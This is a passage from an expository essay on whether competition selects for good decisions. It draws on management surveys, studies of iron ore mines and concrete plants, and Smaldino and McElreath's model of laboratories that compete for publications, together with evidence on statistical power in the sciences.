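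For a study published in 2007, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers ask managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany about 18 practices, such as how they tracked output and dealt with poor performance. The interviewers scored each practice from 1 to 5 without knowing how the firm was doing financially, and the managers didn't know they were being scored. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Management was better at firms with more competitors and worse at family firms that had passed to the eldest son.

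This is evidence for steps 2 and 3, but the causation may run the other way, since a successful firm can afford better managers. The Indian trial removes some of that doubt. Later work by Bloom, Van Reenen and the US Census Bureau covered about 35,000 American plants and attributed more than a fifth of the variation in productivity to management practices, leaving most of it to other factors.

Later surveys asked managers to rate their own firm's management, and the ratings had almost no relation to the firm's productivity. Managers who think they are already doing well have little reason to change, and they may not find out they are wrong until competition forces their firm to close.

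Competition can also improve firms without closing them. Output per hour at American and Canadian iron ore mines had barely risen for years when cheap Brazilian ore began to threaten them in the early 1980s. Output per hour then doubled within a few years. James Schmitz found that most of the improvement came from mines that stayed open and changed their work rules, rather than from bad mines closing. The managers and unions evidently could have made these changes earlier. This supports the claim that competition improves decisions, but mostly through learning.

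Ready-mixed concrete is a better example of competition eliminating inefficient producers. It hardens within hours, so a plant competes only with others nearby. Syverson found that average productivity is higher, and the least productive plants are missing, where construction is dense and buyers can easily switch suppliers. An inefficient plant could survive in an area with little construction because its customers had no other supplier nearby.

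### Which plants close

The least productive plants close more often. But economists had usually measured productivity by dividing a plant's revenue by its inputs, and revenue depends on prices as well as efficiency. In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the effects of price and efficiency by studying products that hardly differ between makers, such as block ice, plywood and concrete, for which the census recorded quantities and prices.

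Two bakeries that each spend 200 an hour illustrate their distinction. The first bakes 110 loaves an hour and sells them for 1.80 each in a poor neighbourhood, so it takes in 198 and loses money. The second bakes 100 and sells them for 2.20 each beside a railway station, so it takes in 220 and makes a profit. If one of them closes, it will be the first, even though it is more efficient.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that plants were more likely to survive if they were physically more efficient or if demand for their product was stronger, and that differences in demand mattered more. Efficient plants tended to charge less, so older studies, which mixed together two influences that partly cancelled out, understated both. New plants also charged lower prices than established ones, which made them look less productive than they were.

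This fits what Alchian and Friedman said, since both wrote about profit, but it gives less support for inferring good reasoning from survival. The owner beside the station may have chosen the site cleverly or inherited it. The strength of selection also varies over time. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues reported in 2020 that the growth and survival of American businesses had become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s.

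### Laboratories that compete for publications

A concrete plant that wastes cement loses money, but a research laboratory that draws careless conclusions may gain if its success depends on how many papers it publishes and journals prefer positive results. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled competition among such laboratories in *The natural selection of bad science*.

The model has 100 laboratories. Each tests hypotheses, of which 10% are true, and publishes whenever a new hypothesis appears to be right. A laboratory detects a true effect with probability $W$, its power, and wrongly "detects" a false one with probability

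$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)e},$$

where $e$ is the effort it puts into rigour, from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives, but it also takes time. The chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given period is $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$. With power fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following results over 1,000 periods.

| Effort | Hypotheses tested | True findings | False findings | Papers | Share of papers that are false |
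|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 78 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 199 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 680 | 88% |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, because it tests more hypotheses, but a reader can't tell which of its findings are true.

In each period one of the older laboratories closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes, as when a professor's student gets a job. Effort falls steadily and the share of false findings rises, although nobody in the model cheats or tries to publish more. Steps 1 and 4 hold, since laboratories differ, pass on their methods and replace one another, but step 3 fails because better reasoning leads to fewer papers.

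In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a paper. Effort kept falling because the model picks ten laboratories at random and lets the most successful of them reproduce. Suppose five of the ten are careful and score 10 each. The other five are careless, and each has a 30% chance of escaping detection and scoring 25; otherwise it scores −75. The careless laboratories average −45, but there is an 83% chance that at least one of them escapes detection, in which case a careless laboratory has the top score and reproduces.

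So the result depends on how much of the reward goes to the winner. In my example, a committee that rejected only laboratories with negative scores would turn away most of the careless ones and none of the careful ones. Smaldino and McElreath think science disproportionately rewards those at the very top. That seems right for permanent jobs at famous universities, but less so for scientific careers in general.

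The model contained a mistake. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt it and got the same results with one exception. According to Smaldino and McElreath's 2023 correction, laboratories in the original program could inherit a tendency to replicate more often, but the program ignored that tendency when they chose what to study. With the error fixed, laboratories replicate enthusiastically for a brief period, and then effort declines as it did in the original. Both original authors took part in the rebuilding, so it checked the program more than it independently assessed the assumptions.

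### Six decades of small samples

As evidence that this happens in real science, Smaldino and McElreath cite data on statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most studies in his field had too little power. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and the year of publication explained about 0.1% of the variation, so the many appeals for larger samples seemed to have had no effect.

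A researcher might ignore such appeals because weak studies can produce more positive results from the same number of participants. In the simplest kind of experiment, detecting a small effect 80% of the time takes nearly 800 people, while detecting it 24% of the time takes about 157. With 800 people, a researcher can therefore run one strong study or five weak ones. If one hypothesis in ten is true and 5% of the false ones look true by chance, the strong study will produce 0.125 positive results on average, and the five weak ones will produce 0.345 in total. About 36% of the positive results from strong studies will be false, compared with about 65% of those from weak ones.

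Other researchers found similarly low statistical power. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, examined 3,801 recent papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience and estimated median power at 12% for small effects, 44% for medium ones and 73% for large ones. Studies in more influential journals had lower power. Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2017), in *Low statistical power in biomedical science*, found that about half of studies in three areas of medical research had power of 20% or less.

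Statistical power has risen in psychology, so the claim that nothing has improved is now out of date for that field. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, extracted 487,996 test results from 35,515 papers published between 1975 and 2017. Average power over the period was 23% for small effects and 59% for medium ones. It began to rise after 2010, when psychologists were arguing publicly about findings that had failed to replicate, and reached 31% and 68% by 2017. However, Schneck found no substantial decline in signs that researchers or journals favoured significant results.

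Nobody knows how much of the literature is false, either. Schneck estimated that 16% of significant findings were false if half of the hypotheses psychologists test are true, and 57% if a tenth are, but nobody can observe what share of them are true. His estimates also could not explain why 73% of published results were significant, so at least one of his assumptions must be wrong.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016), in a post titled *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, welcomed the model because he too saw incentives for scientists to chase statistical significance, and for scientists and journals to ignore the possibility that their published results were spurious. Some evidence of the pressure to publish comes from the French national research centre, where biologists hired in 2013 had published an average of 22 papers, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005. But the record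 of statistical power supports the model less directly than it seems to. The model predicts that methods get worse, while measured power stayed level for decades and then rose. Power in the model also covers the whole process of reaching a conclusion, so it can be high in a laboratory that uses small samples. Samples might have stayed small simply because participants are expensive.

Smaldino and McElreath admit that their evidence can't separate two explanations for small samples. One scientist may know that her samples are too small and use them anyway, because she needs papers to get a job. Another may sincerely believe that his are large enough, because his supervisor taught him so and did well. Their papers could look exactly alike, even though she is choosing sensibly for her career and he is mistaken about statistics.
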